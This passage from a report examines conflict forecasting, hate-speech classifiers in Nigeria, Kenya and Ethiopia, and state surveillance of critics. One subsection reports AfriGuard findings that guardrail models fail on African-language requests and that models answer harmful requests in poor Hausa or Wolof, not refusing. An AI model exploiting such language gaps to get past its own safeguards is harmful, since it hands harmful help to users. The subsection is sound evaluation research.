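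The study found that the models reached an AUC of 0.84 for escalations mostly by identifying the kinds of places where violence tends to increase sharply. They were poor at predicting when it would. Most of their predictive power came from features that barely change, such as rugged terrain, remoteness and religious or ethnic diversity. Adding data on natural disasters, weather or commodity prices seldom improved the forecasts. Election data did seem to improve them, though by varying amounts.

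The clearest test removed the differences between places, so the models had to predict whether each place would be more or less violent than its own average. They explained about 1% of this variation in Indonesia, and in Colombia they did slightly worse than a forecast that every place would stay at its average.

This also helps explain why the Liberian scores were lower. A model can easily get a high AUC when the sample contains many places that are always peaceful, and the Liberian officials had already left out most of those places.

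The researchers offer several explanations for the failure to predict timing. Their records may be too short, or may omit factors such as a collapse of trust between neighbours. Violence may also depend on accidents that no data would reveal. Or the authorities may have spotted the danger themselves and sent in troops, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

This is discouraging for election programs, but not useless. An election has a known date, which the models lacked, and a list of persistent hot spots is a reasonable basis for deciding months ahead where to place monitors. Such a list would still have missed newly violent places, such as Tana River in Kenya in 2012.

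### Forecasting systems in 2025 and 2026

The best-known public system is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Every month it forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for countries and for squares of land about 50 kilometres across.

VIEWS has a respectable record at the country level. PRIO (2025) reports that the system correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. Wars tend to last, so the previous year's list would probably have got several of these right too, but PRIO does not give that comparison. Its predicted death tolls lean low. For 2026 the system forecast 4,300 battle deaths in Sudan, although about 7,200 people had already died there in 2025. The Sudan forecast had more than doubled in a month as the war worsened, so the system was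 partly reacting to events.

Violence is harder to forecast in small areas because deaths there are so rare. Hegre, who leads VIEWS, says 99.5% of the values in its data are zeros. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested several systems on the year to July 2025. In that year, 1,168 of 13,110 grid squares in Africa and part of the Middle East, or 8.9%, had at least one death.

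When events are this rare, AUC can make a model look much better than it is. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only the past pattern of violence and has an AUC of 0.93 over a 36-month forecast. Its average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was only 27%. That is far better than guessing, but anyone using the model to catch most of the violence would still get many false alarms. The best VIEWS model did only marginally better over the full period, and worse in the first three months.

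In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), a new model called HydraNet and the 2020 version of VIEWS both clearly beat a no-change forecast on most measures. HydraNet, which used no political or economic data, also beat VIEWS on average precision. Iacus and colleagues likewise found that recent violence and its spread from neighbouring areas improved short-range forecasts most, while slow-moving conditions added little. Similarly, in Colombia and Indonesia, detailed histories of violence predicted about as well as hundreds of social and economic factors, because a place's history already reflects most of what its terrain and poverty would add to a forecast.

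The newest models' forecasts are more accurate but still extend only a short way ahead. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tested its model over six months because 12 months is probably too far ahead to predict changes in violence reliably. Six months would cover most election campaigns. But VIEWS's main forecasts are of battle deaths in wars that involve a state, so a riot at a polling station that kills two people would hardly register in them.

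It is also unclear how anyone uses the forecasts. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to the project's funder, lists the British, German and Canadian governments among the users, but adds that political sensitivities prevent the team from learning how the forecasts affect decisions. PRIO still gave itself the top mark for strengthening its partners' early warning and early action. One project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization may provide better evidence, because it aims to build the forecasts into the rules that release money ahead of a food crisis. An official could then no longer ignore the warning, and a false alarm would send food aid to a place that turned out to need it less urgently.

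## Automated hate-speech detection in Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia

Hate-speech detection software needs to be checked, as the Liberian forecasts were, on the cases it did not flag as well as those it did. Nobody can read every post on a social network, but people can label a random sample, nearly all of it harmless, and compare the software's labels with their own. Researchers have begun to do this for posts from Nigeria and Kenya, and the software performs much worse than earlier tests suggested.

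### Why hand-picked test data mislead

Random sampling takes a lot of labelling when the target is rare. In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 30,000 random Nigerian tweets and found 49 hateful ones, a base rate of 0.16%. Most researchers avoid this work by searching for slurs and insults and labelling the results. About 31% of the examples in the usual English-language datasets are hateful.

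This is a sensible way to gather training examples but a bad way to test. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it reads 10,000 tweets from each kind of source:

| | Hand-picked tweets | Random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 3,100 | 16 |
| Not hateful | 6,900 | 9,984 |
| Hateful and flagged | 2,480 | 13 |
| Not hateful but flagged | 345 | 499 |
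| Precision | 88% | 2.5% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, and only the base rate differs. In practice the classifier also does worse on a random sample, because a keyword search finds the obvious cases. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets that the Nigerian team found through keywords contained none of the search terms, compared with about 94% of those in the random sample. A classifier that had only memorised the search terms would do well on the keyword set and miss nearly all the hateful tweets in the random sample.

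The team took some trouble to build a better classifier. Its four annotators came from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani communities. They labelled about 1,600 tweets from keyword searches, then another 2,400 that a model had picked out as likely to be hateful, retraining the model after every hundred. The researchers also took an existing language model and trained it further on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets, so that it had seen plenty of local English and Pidgin before it saw any labels. They tested this model and others on the random sample and on about 2,000 tweets that ten models had scored highest, half of which were hateful. The scores are average precision:

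| Model | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Nigerian tweets and labels | 89% | 34% |
| Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments | 60% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5, with no training examples | 60% | 3% |
| Trained on labelled American posts | 52% | 0.6% |

The Nigerian model scored 83% on a third set, held back from the training data. Its scores on the hand-picked tests thus ranged from 83% to 90%, compared with 34% on the random sample. The 34% is still far better than guessing, which would score about 0.16%. But at no threshold were the model's precision and recall both above 50%, and the researchers concluded that it should not remove tweets by itself.

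The model trained on American posts was nearly useless, partly because it misclassified text in Nigerian languages. It gave very high hate scores to the Hausa greeting for "how are you" because one of the words is spelled like an American slur for Jews.

### One day on Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to eight languages and four countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. They drew 20,000 random tweets for each language or country from a complete record of posts on Twitter (now X) in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, and had three people label each one. They then tested publicly available classifiers. Average precision was 87% on short sentences written to probe known weaknesses, 40% on the datasets researchers normally use, and 9% on the random tweets.

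In Kenya, about 0.2% of the tweets were hateful. Perspective scored highest there, also at 9%, compared with 32% on existing Kenyan datasets. The team found no open-source classifier made for Kenya.

These Kenyan figures are rough because they rest on only 31 hateful tweets. If a classifier caught 15 of the 31, its true recall on Kenyan tweets could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The sample also comes from a single Wednesday six weeks after the 2022 election, when the result was settled. A day during a disputed count would probably have a higher share of hateful tweets and a different mix of insults and targets.

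HateDay suggests that the poor scores come from a mismatch between the kinds of hate researchers have studied and the kinds people actually post. Across the 12 languages and countries, performance was better where the two matched more closely, and it had no significant relationship with the amount of labelled data. Existing datasets contain plenty of religious hate but too little hate aimed at political groups, which is a serious problem for anyone monitoring an election. Twelve data points are too few to be conclusive, but collecting many more examples may not help much if they cover the wrong targets.

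### What Twitter removed

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took larger samples of the same day's tweets and examined what Twitter had done about them. They counted tweets as hateful only if Twitter's rules prohibited them as such at the time. Of 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages, 706 (0.29%) were hateful, and 60 of those (0.025% of the sample) were violent. The paper's main text also gives a figure of 0.42%, which does not match these counts.

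HateDay had found an average of 0.7% on the same day. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of hate speech, because HateDay included attacks on political groups, which Twitter's rules did not protect. In German, where most of the hate in HateDay was political, the base rate fell from 1.0% to 0.25%. So a change of definition can change the base rate by a factor of four without any change to the software.

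Scores for Nigeria also changed. The classifier built for Nigeria scored 31% in HateDay, but in the audit, which also tested that classifier, the best score on Nigerian tweets was 5%, from Perspective. The narrower definition may explain part of the drop. The audit also had only 51 hateful Nigerian tweets, so chance could have had a large effect. A program should not rely on a single published score, even one from its own country.

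Five months after the tweets appeared, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. The other 20% included tweets that users had deleted themselves, and only about 9% disappeared because Twitter had suspended the account. After the researchers controlled for language and account type, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content 17 points, so Twitter could act against content when it chose to. In the Kenyan sample, 6 of 59 hateful tweets had gone, and in the Nigerian sample, 4 of 51.

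The researchers also report that Twitter treated violent hate no more strictly than other hate. The evidence for this is weaker because, with 60 violent tweets, they could only have detected a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. Elon Musk bought Twitter one month into the five-month period, but the researchers attribute most of the inaction to the previous management, which had already had weeks to act.

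The eight languages were Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, none of which is indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers needed widely used languages that already had a public hate-speech dataset. That rule is reasonable, but it excludes the languages where detection is likely to be worst. The Kenyan and Nigerian samples only partly fill the gap, because people in those countries tweet mainly in English.

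The audit also tested GPT-5.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, which had to answer yes or no for each tweet. It had high recall but very low precision. The prompt may partly explain this, because it defined hate more broadly than the human labellers did. It covered age, disability and caste, and listed "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group as a common form of hate. Some apparent false alarms may therefore have fitted the prompt's definition without breaking any Twitter rule. But the other models failed in much the same way. The researchers traced these errors partly to offensive tweets, which were abusive or profane without attacking a protected group and made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores. Other errors came from tweets that quoted hate speech to report or condemn it.

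### Why a poor judge can still be a good sorter

A classifier that is too inaccurate to remove posts by itself can still work quite well for triage, where people use its scores to choose which posts to read first. Triage only requires the classifier to rank hateful posts higher than chance would, not to be right about each one.

In the audit, about half of the hateful tweets were among the top 3.2% by score. At the audit's base rate, a million tweets would include 2,900 hateful ones, and the top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. Deleting all 32,000 would remove more than 30,000 harmless tweets. But a moderator who read them would find a hateful tweet about every 22 tweets, instead of every 345 in an unsorted feed.

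The classifier trained for Nigeria was even better at sorting tweets. Nigerians posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that moderators who read the 1% it scored highest, or 9,200 tweets a day, would catch 60% of the hateful ones. At 100 tweets an hour, this would take about 12 people working full days. Roughly one in ten of the tweets they read would be hateful.

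Returns then fall steeply. Reading the top 10% would raise the share of hateful tweets found only to 76%. By the same arithmetic, moderators would have to read another 83,000 tweets to find about 235 more hateful ones, or one in 350. The classifier doesn't detect the kind of hate that remains, so those tweets are spread almost as thinly as they would be without sorting.

For Kenya, reading the 10% of tweets that a classifier ranks as most likely to be hateful would mean reading 19,300 tweets a day. In most of the places HateDay covered, this would catch 70–90% of the hate. The real workload would be larger because the researchers could identify the country of only about a quarter of Twitter's users. A well-funded election program could probably manage it for a few weeks. Umati had six people reading by hand, who recorded an average of six statements a day, which suggests that a decent classifier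 might have saved them a lot of reading.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated doing this all year for a whole platform, with three moderators reading each of the top-ranked tweets in the eight languages. The moderation staff that Twitter reported in 2023 would have prevented about a quarter of the likes, replies and shares that hateful tweets received, and close to none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The cost of preventing 80% is 2.9% of Twitter's annual revenue in the paper's main text, but 7.9% in its supplement. The researchers argue that the work would cost less than the largest fines for failing to do it, which are 6% of revenue in the European Union and 10% in Britain. If the higher figure is right, this is true only of the British fine.

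An early-warning program should also not copy one part of their ranking. They multiply the hate score by a measure of the reactions a tweet gets in its first ten minutes, so a tweet with no reactions scores zero and goes to the bottom. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had none. Ranking this way suits a company that wants fewer people to see hate speech, but a message telling three friends where to meet and what to bring for an attack may get no reactions and would then be ranked last.

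### Words that change meaning between towns

About 77% of the tweets in the Nigerian collection were in English, 7% in Pidgin, and 1% each in Hausa and Yoruba. Umati's monitors had also found few Kenyan posts written purely in ethnic languages. But the English is a local variety that is often mixed with another language in the same sentence, and the insult may be in either language.

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) built *AfriHate*, a collection of hate-speech datasets for 15 African languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya, Somali, Swahili, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin. Twitter's data service could search by language for only two of the 15, Amharic and Tigrinya. For the rest, the team had to search by keyword, place or account and then work out which language each tweet was in. Existing tools did this badly because some tweets mix languages and some people write the same language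 in different scripts, so the team trained its own.

Keywords also had problems. In northern Nigeria, *aboki* means "friend", but in the south it can be an insult. Most of the Hausa tweets the team collected with a list of abusive words were neutral. To find slang that no dictionary lists, the researchers asked social-media influencers to have their followers send in insults anonymously.

Even the most explicit phrases are unreliable signs of hate speech out of context. Tonneau and colleagues searched a full day's tweets, 375 million in all, for nine phrases that called outright for killing a racial or religious group. They read all 90 matches and judged only five to be real instances of violent hate.

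Labelling hate speech requires people who know the language and the local disputes, and they are hard to hire. The usual online marketplaces for this work have very few speakers of African languages, so Muhammad and colleagues recruited and trained native speakers themselves. Seven of the languages, including Hausa and Pidgin, had only three annotators each. Annotators often disagreed, and agreement for Somali and Tigrinya was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. A classifier trained on such labels learns the opinions of a few people who often disagree with each other.

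The team then compared specialised models with general ones. The table gives the average F1 score across three categories: hateful, abusive and neutral. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The specialised model was trained on the labelled tweets in all 15 languages. GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, was given either no examples or 20.

| Language | Specialised model | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
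|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 91 | 74 | 85 |
| Hausa | 82 | 57 | 58 |
| Oromo | 78 | 60 | 72 |
| Tigrinya | 78 | 46 | 60 |
| Amharic | 75 | 62 | 68 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 69 | 66 | 65 |
| Average of all 15 | 78 | 62 | 71 |

The specialised model outperformed GPT-4o in most languages, and by a wide margin in Hausa and Tigrinya. GPT-4o did better where there were very few labelled examples of hate speech. The Yoruba data included only 150 hateful tweets, and GPT-4o scored 53 on the hateful category, against 12 for the specialised model. A general model given a few examples is therefore a reasonable start for a language without data, but a model trained on local labels is better once those labels exist. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) describes a further step, adapting language models to African social-media text before training them on labelled data, and uses AfriHate as one of its tests.

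These scores have the weakness that the Nigerian study exposed. The team gathered most of the tweets by keyword, and 58% of the Tigrinya tweets and 45% of the Amharic ones are hateful. Precision would be far lower in an ordinary feed, where well under 1% of posts would be hateful. Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use models built on their data for automated removal, and that native or near-native speakers should review whatever the models flag.

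### Facebook in Ethiopia and Kenya

From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopia's federal government fought a war against Tigrayan forces in the north. A 2020 law had made hate speech a crime, but Facebook mostly decided what stayed on its platform. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 showed that Facebook had ranked Ethiopia among the countries most at risk but lacked hate-speech classifiers for the country's main languages.

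Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied in November 2021 that it had people reviewing posts in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali. By then it had added automatic detection for Amharic and Oromo, but not for Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, so it relied more on users' reports in that language.

Meta also said that between May and October 2021 it acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia, and found about 98% of them before any user reported them. That 98% is a share of the posts Meta acted on, not a measure of recall, because it leaves out everything Meta missed. A company that removed 100 of 3,000 hateful posts, and found 98 of those 100 itself, could report the same percentage with a recall of about 3%. That recall is in line with a 2021 estimate, cited by Tonneau and colleagues, that Facebook removed only 3–5% of the hate speech on its platform worldwide.

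Outsiders could not measure Meta's recall on ordinary posts, but the campaign group Global Witness tested part of the system using advertisements, which Facebook checks before publishing. In 2022 it submitted 12 advertisements in Amharic that contained real examples of hate speech from Facebook, including calls to kill people for their ethnicity. It scheduled them for a later date so it could delete them before anyone saw them. Facebook approved all 12. Meta replied that it should not have approved them and that it had invested heavily in safety in Ethiopia, adding staff who knew the country and its languages. Global Witness then submitted two more, and Facebook approved those too.

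Global Witness repeated the test in Kenya with the legal group Foxglove, shortly before the August 2022 election. The two groups submitted 20 advertisements in English and Swahili, with hateful statements taken from Kenyan politics since 2007. Facebook approved the Swahili ones. It first rejected English ones for breaking its grammar and profanity rules, then approved them after the testers edited the wording. Meta said it had teams of Swahili speakers and software to detect hate speech in Kenya, but that people and machines both make mistakes. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission gave Facebook a week to comply with Kenyan law or face suspension, but government ministers quickly ruled out a shutdown.

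These tests are small, but they are strong evidence that Facebook's checks missed most such advertisements. If the checks had caught even one in five, the chance that all 14 Ethiopian advertisements would get through would have been about 4%. The advertisements should also have been easy to catch, because their wording was explicit and Facebook reviewed them before publication. The tests do not measure false alarms, because Global Witness submitted no harmless advertisements, so a system that rejected everything would have passed. They also do not show how well Facebook handled ordinary posts, which may go through different checks.

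A lawsuit in Kenya concerns Facebook posts that attacked Meareg Amare by name in the autumn of 2021. He was a Tigrayan chemistry professor who lived in Bahir Dar, in Ethiopia's Amhara region. According to his son, Abrham Meareg, the family reported the posts, but Facebook took no action until after gunmen had killed the professor outside his home that November. In December 2022 the son sued Meta in Nairobi, where the company's contractor had moderated posts from the region. Fisseha Tekle, a researcher at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, joined him as petitioners. They want a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims and changes to the way Facebook promotes and moderates posts. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case, without deciding whether Meta was at fault.

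To win, the petitioners will have to connect particular posts to a particular killing, which Umati never managed to do. But unlike Umati, they have a named victim whose family says it warned the company before he died. If that account holds up, the company failed to respond to a warning, and it would not have needed a better Amharic classifier to avoid that failure.

### Safety filters for AI models

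Companies that run AI models have the same language problem when they screen user requests. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text for training language models. It also compared three models from 2024 and 2025 on standard language tasks, and all three did worst in African languages. On tasks such as sorting texts by topic and answering questions about a passage, GPT-4o averaged 78% in African languages and 93% in western European ones.

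*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Oromo and Swahili. An AI model wrote scenarios set in particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected the machine translations. Pairing harmless and harmful requests is a good design because a filter has to identify what the user wants and can't pass just by reacting to a tense topic such as ethnic conflict.

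Guardrail models are classifiers built to label requests to an AI system as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of those tested had F1 scores of 53% or less, on a test where half the requests are harmful and a coin toss would score about 50%. General-purpose language models did better than the guardrail models. In AfriHate the specialised model usually did better, but it had been trained on African data and most of the guardrail models had not. Small guardrail models that Azime and colleagues trained on their own examples performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

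They also found that models often answered harmful requests in Hausa or Wolof too poor to be useful, rather than refusing them. A company that counted these answers as refusals would overestimate how safe its model was, and the protection would disappear as the model got better at the language.

The scores in AfriGuard are probably still too high. The requests were originally written in English, so they contain less slang and code-mixing than real users' requests would. Half of them are harmful, so precision is far higher on this test than it would be in use, as it was with the hand-picked tweets.

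## Monitoring turned on critics in Ethiopia and the United States

The operators of the classifier that mistook a Hausa greeting for a slur would want to fix that error. But monitoring can also do harm that the people in charge don't regard as an error. More accurate software would not have protected the journalists whom Ethiopian courts have jailed under a law against dangerous speech, or the students whose visas the United States has cancelled over their political views.

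### Ethiopia's 2020 law

Ethiopia had good reason to worry about incitement. *Analysis of Ethiopia’s Hate Speech and Disinformation Prevention and Suppression Proclamation* (2020), a critique by the African digital-rights group CIPESA, cites news reports from autumn 2019. In one, the government confirmed that ethnic clashes had killed thousands of people and displaced millions. Another reported 67 deaths in further unrest that October. Abebe (2024) writes in *Understanding Ethiopia’s Hate Speech Law, Protecting Freedom of Expression* that the government was quick to link the clashes to viral speech and disinformation.

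Ethiopia's parliament passed the Hate Speech and Disinformation Prevention and Suppression Proclamation on 13 February 2020. The state news agency's report, *House Approves Hate Speech, Disinformation Proclamation, Other 7 Bills* (ENA, 2020), records 23 votes against and two abstentions. The law took effect on 23 March.

Ethiopia's *Hate Speech and Disinformation Prevention and Suppression Proclamation* (Federal Negarit Gazette, 2020) creates two offences. Hate speech is speech that "deliberately promotes hatred, discrimination or attack" against people because of their ethnicity, religion, race, gender or disability. Disinformation is false speech that is highly likely to cause disturbance, violence or conflict, spread by someone who knew or should have known it was false. Both offences require spreading the speech to many people, and the law expressly excludes liking and tagging on social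 media. It also exempts academic work, news reports, political critique, art and religious teaching.

| Offence | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Up to 2 years | Or up to 100,000 birr |
| Disinformation | Up to 1 year | Or up to 50,000 birr |
| Either, through a broadcaster, the press or an account with over 5,000 followers | Up to 3 years | Or up to 100,000 birr |
| Hate speech that leads to an attack | 1 to 5 years | None |
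| Disinformation that leads to violence or disturbance | 2 to 5 years | None |

The follower rule resembles Benesch's point that influential speakers are more dangerous. But in her test, a speaker's influence matters only if the message is inflammatory and the audience susceptible. The Ethiopian law raises the maximum sentence for people with large followings whatever the post's likely effect, so the heavier penalties fall mainly on journalists, broadcasters and politicians.

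The law's Amharic version is authoritative, and *New Media Legislations and Their Implementations in Ethiopia* (Assefa, 2023), a review for an Ethiopian rights organisation, points out that it differs from the English. In Amharic, hate speech must incite hatred, which is harder to prove than promoting it. But the Amharic also lets a court impose both prison and a fine on someone with a large following.

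Social media companies must remove hate speech or disinformation within 24 hours of a notification. The law doesn't specify who may send one, and no court has to rule first that the post is illegal.

### The arguments over the law

The Ethiopian government argued that hate speech had become a serious and growing problem that needed its own law. International law requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, and most democracies have hate-speech laws, with the United States as the main exception. The proclamation also repealed an even vaguer article of the criminal code, which punished anyone who by any means fomented dissension or aroused hatred.

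Violence in mid-2020 strengthened the government's argument. The murder of the popular Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa set off ethnic attacks in Oromia, his home region. According to The Conversation's *Why Ethiopia's one-year-old hate speech law is off the mark*, the Ethiopian Human Rights Commission found that online hate speech had triggered the violence by inciting attacks on minorities, and the platforms did not remove the posts within the required 24 hours. Facebook moderated content in Ethiopian languages poorly, so the government could not rely on the company to deal with the problem.

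Critics mostly accepted that the danger was real but objected to criminal penalties for such loosely defined speech. The law never defines "hatred", and the United Nations expert on freedom of expression warned that it could reach far beyond what international law allows. The UN's Rabat Plan of Action lists six factors to weigh before punishing hate speech: context, the speaker's status, intent, content, reach and the likelihood of harm. The Ethiopian hate-speech offence doesn't require a likelihood of violence. ARTICLE 19's *Ethiopia* called for the law's immediate revision and urged the government not to use the COVID-19 pandemic as a pretext for abusing it. The Conversation's legal critique predicted that officials would use the law against opponents, as they had used the anti-terrorism law.

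Critics also disliked that the government had drafted Ethiopia's hate-speech law by itself. Volunteer lawyers, journalists and scholars drafted the country's new media law, passed a year later, in consultation with the people it would affect.

The critics were right about abuse, but the vague definition of hatred was only part of the cause. In the best-documented cases, prosecutors and courts ignored protections already in the law.

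### Charges under the 2020 law

Yayesew Shimelis was the first journalist charged under the law. On 26 March 2020, three days after it took effect, he told his hundreds of thousands of Facebook followers that the government had ordered 200,000 burial places to prepare for COVID-19. He apologised the same day, and police arrested him the next day. Fasil (2020), in *News update*, reports that a court granted him bail on 15 April and that the police appealed, lost, and then said they suspected him of terrorism. On 20 April, judges rejected that claim and granted bail again, but the police still kept him. Prosecutors charged him with disinformation the next day. Devex's *Hate speech and disinformation concerns escalate in Ethiopia* dates his release to 23 April.

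A false claim about mass graves could cause panic, so the disinformation offence was arguably meant for posts like this. But he had apologised within a day, and the police found an offence only after detaining him.

Ethiopia postponed its 2020 election because of the pandemic and voted in June 2021. The new law played little part in the election. By its first anniversary that spring, prosecutors had brought a handful of disinformation cases and had not indicted anyone for hate speech, although ethnic incitement was the main reason for passing the law. The government instead held leading opponents on terrorism charges. Africanews' *Ethiopia frees opposition leader Eskinder Nega* (2022) reports that the authorities jailed Eskinder, Jawar Mohammed and other leading opposition figures in July 2020, after the unrest over Hachalu's murder, and pardoned them in January 2022, so they were in prison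 during the election.

Prosecutors had brought few charges under the 2020 law by mid-2023, but Assefa found that they cited it when they asked judges for more time to hold suspects. This let them get around the 2021 media law, which banned pre-trial detention for media offences. A count of charges would therefore understate the 2020 law's effect, because an accusation that never reached trial could still keep a journalist in jail.

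Convictions came later. The three best-documented ones are all from the Somali Region in eastern Ethiopia, and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group, investigated each of them.

The first was of Muhiyadin Mohamed Abdullahi, who was sentenced to two years in prison in May 2024. He had written on Facebook that he was "angry and sad" about road closures for a holiday celebrated by "nonbelievers" who were "cursed in the Quran". Of the three, his post came closest to hate speech, because it insulted people for their religion. But it did not call for violence, and he could have argued that it was religious teaching. CPJ's *Ethiopian journalist Muhiyadin Mohamed Abdullahi sentenced to 2 years in prison* (2024), which relies partly on an anonymous source, reports that security officers held him for six days without outside contact. Police later refused to release him after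 he posted bail.

The case of Ahmed Awga, who founded the Jigjiga Television Network, is much clearer. Police arrested him in April 2025, after he interviewed a man whose son died following an alleged police beating. The charge sheet accused him of Facebook posts that referred to a "so-called election" and complained of "only killing and death". CPJ's *Ahmed Abdi Omar*, which uses his legal name, compared the charges with the prosecution's screenshots and found that none of his posts from the date in question matched the allegations. One screenshot showed a post that someone else had written and tagged him in. Under the law, even tagging another person is not dissemination, and he had only been tagged. The exemption for political critique should have covered the words even if he had written them, but he was sentenced to two years.

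The regional president, Mustafa Mohammed Omar, denied that anyone in the region was in jail for online posts. He said that Ahmed and three others faced charges that included "harming the reputation of security agencies", which is not an offence under the 2020 law. CPJ's *Ethiopian journalist Ahmed Awga sentenced to 2 years in prison* (2025) reports that he also called the regional courts independent. Ahmed left prison on 26 August after his sentence was set aside in circumstances that remain unclear.

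Police arrested the third journalist, the freelancer Mukhtar Sheikh Mohammed, in June 2025 over Facebook posts, several of which said that a district hospital lacked equipment. CPJ's *Mukhtar Sheikh Mohammed* gives his account. Officers threatened him, then promised to drop the case if he signed a statement that he had written the posts. The next day a court heard the case in under an hour, without giving him time to find a lawyer. A day later it sentenced him to two years, based mostly on the statement. Prosecutors had called the posts "defamatory", although Ethiopia had ended criminal penalties for media defamation in 2021. A higher court overturned the conviction 11 days later.

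These cases show that local officials can use the law against people who embarrass them, but not how often they do. Press-freedom groups track journalists, so their records might omit any convictions of people who really did incite ethnic attacks.

### Arrests under other laws

Some of the harshest treatment of Ethiopian journalists was unrelated to hate speech. War broke out in Tigray in November 2020, and the government twice declared a state of emergency. Police arrested many journalists in this period and released many of them without charge.

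Five journalists have been in detention since 2023 on terrorism-related charges over their reporting on unrest in the Amhara region. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) reports CPJ's allegation that the authorities were pressing them to admit involvement in the insurgency and apologise in return for release. allAfrica's *Media Watchdog Calls On Ethiopia to Free Detained Journalists* (2026) cites media reports that more than 300 people facing terrorism charges had received similar requests. Prosecutors instead used the criminal code against Taye Dendea, a former state minister of peace, in a case over social media posts. Addis Standard's *Federal high court acquits Taye Dendea on two charges* reports that the court ordered him to defend himself on a third.

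Prosecutors sometimes switched laws within a case, as they had with Yayesew. Human Rights Watch's *Ethiopia* (2025) reports that police detained seven journalists from the private broadcaster EBS on terrorism allegations in March 2025, after a woman said on air that soldiers had raped her. She later withdrew the claim on a state-owned channel. The authorities released all seven, but two were still awaiting trial for spreading hateful information. Repealing the 2020 law would therefore have left prosecutors with many other charges to use.

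The media regulator can also punish news organisations without going to court. In October 2025 it suspended nine Ethiopian correspondents of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), citing the media and hate-speech laws. It later reinstated seven and permanently barred the other two, who covered the war-torn Amhara and Tigray regions. DW said the regulator had given no specific examples of violations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Another Blow to Media Freedom in Ethiopia* (2025). The regulator replied that it had already tried discussions and written warnings, including a final warning in September 2022 (Civicus Monitor). Those warnings may have been detailed, but one from three years earlier is weak support for an accusation made without examples.

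Pressure increased before the election of 1 June 2026, which the ruling Prosperity Party won with about 90% of the reported seats. Scores of journalists faced arrest in the preceding months, according to Civicus Monitor's *Authorities intensify media crackdown ahead of national elections* (2026). The electoral board required media organisations to take an oath acknowledging that publishing "false information about the Board" was illegal, according to an Amnesty International statement reported by News Trends (2026). The oath let the board judge what journalists could write about it, although they were supposed to scrutinise it.

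A week after the vote, police detained the journalist Salsawit Baynesagn for about 12 days. Her family suspected it was because of videos in which she criticised the government and others for their silence over killings of Orthodox Christians in Oromia. If they were right, the police had jailed someone for reporting the kind of violence an early-warning program needs to hear about. Such an arrest gives other witnesses a reason to stay silent, just as people in Kenya's Rift Valley were afraid to complain to the police in 2007.

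### Shutting down the internet

Some governments have restricted everyone's speech at once. Tanzania cut internet access on 29 October 2025, as protests broke out on election day, and kept most people offline for about five days. When service returned, Tanzanians received texts warning them not to share images that could cause panic. Uganda's communications regulator ordered operators to suspend public internet access two days before the vote of 15 January 2026, citing misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement to violence. A shutdown amounts to a classifier that flags every message. It has perfect recall for online incitement, but its precision equals the base rate, which was a fraction of 1% in the Nigerian and Kenyan samples. It also stops people from correcting rumours, as the Mombasa resident did with his photograph of the intact church, and it delays reports of police violence.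 Tanzania's death toll was disputed partly because so little footage got out during the killing.

### "Catch and Revoke"

The American case concerns foreigners, whom the government can punish without a criminal charge by taking away their right to stay. On 6 March 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was starting an "AI-fueled" effort called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other US-designated terrorist groups. The report described AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts.

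Its sources were unnamed senior officials, but later accounts repeated the AI claim as fact. For example, *The Trump Administration's Increased Use of Social Media Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025) includes it in a description of the policy that Rubio announced. The table separates what the government has said publicly from what comes from unnamed officials or press reports.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
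| AI-assisted review of tens of thousands of students' accounts | Unnamed officials |
| At least 300 visas revoked by March 2025 | Rubio, at a press conference |
| Student visa applicants must make their accounts public | State Department cable |
| Officials screen accounts for antisemitism and support for terrorism | Homeland Security statement |
| 100,000 visas revoked, including 8,000 student visas | State Department announcement |
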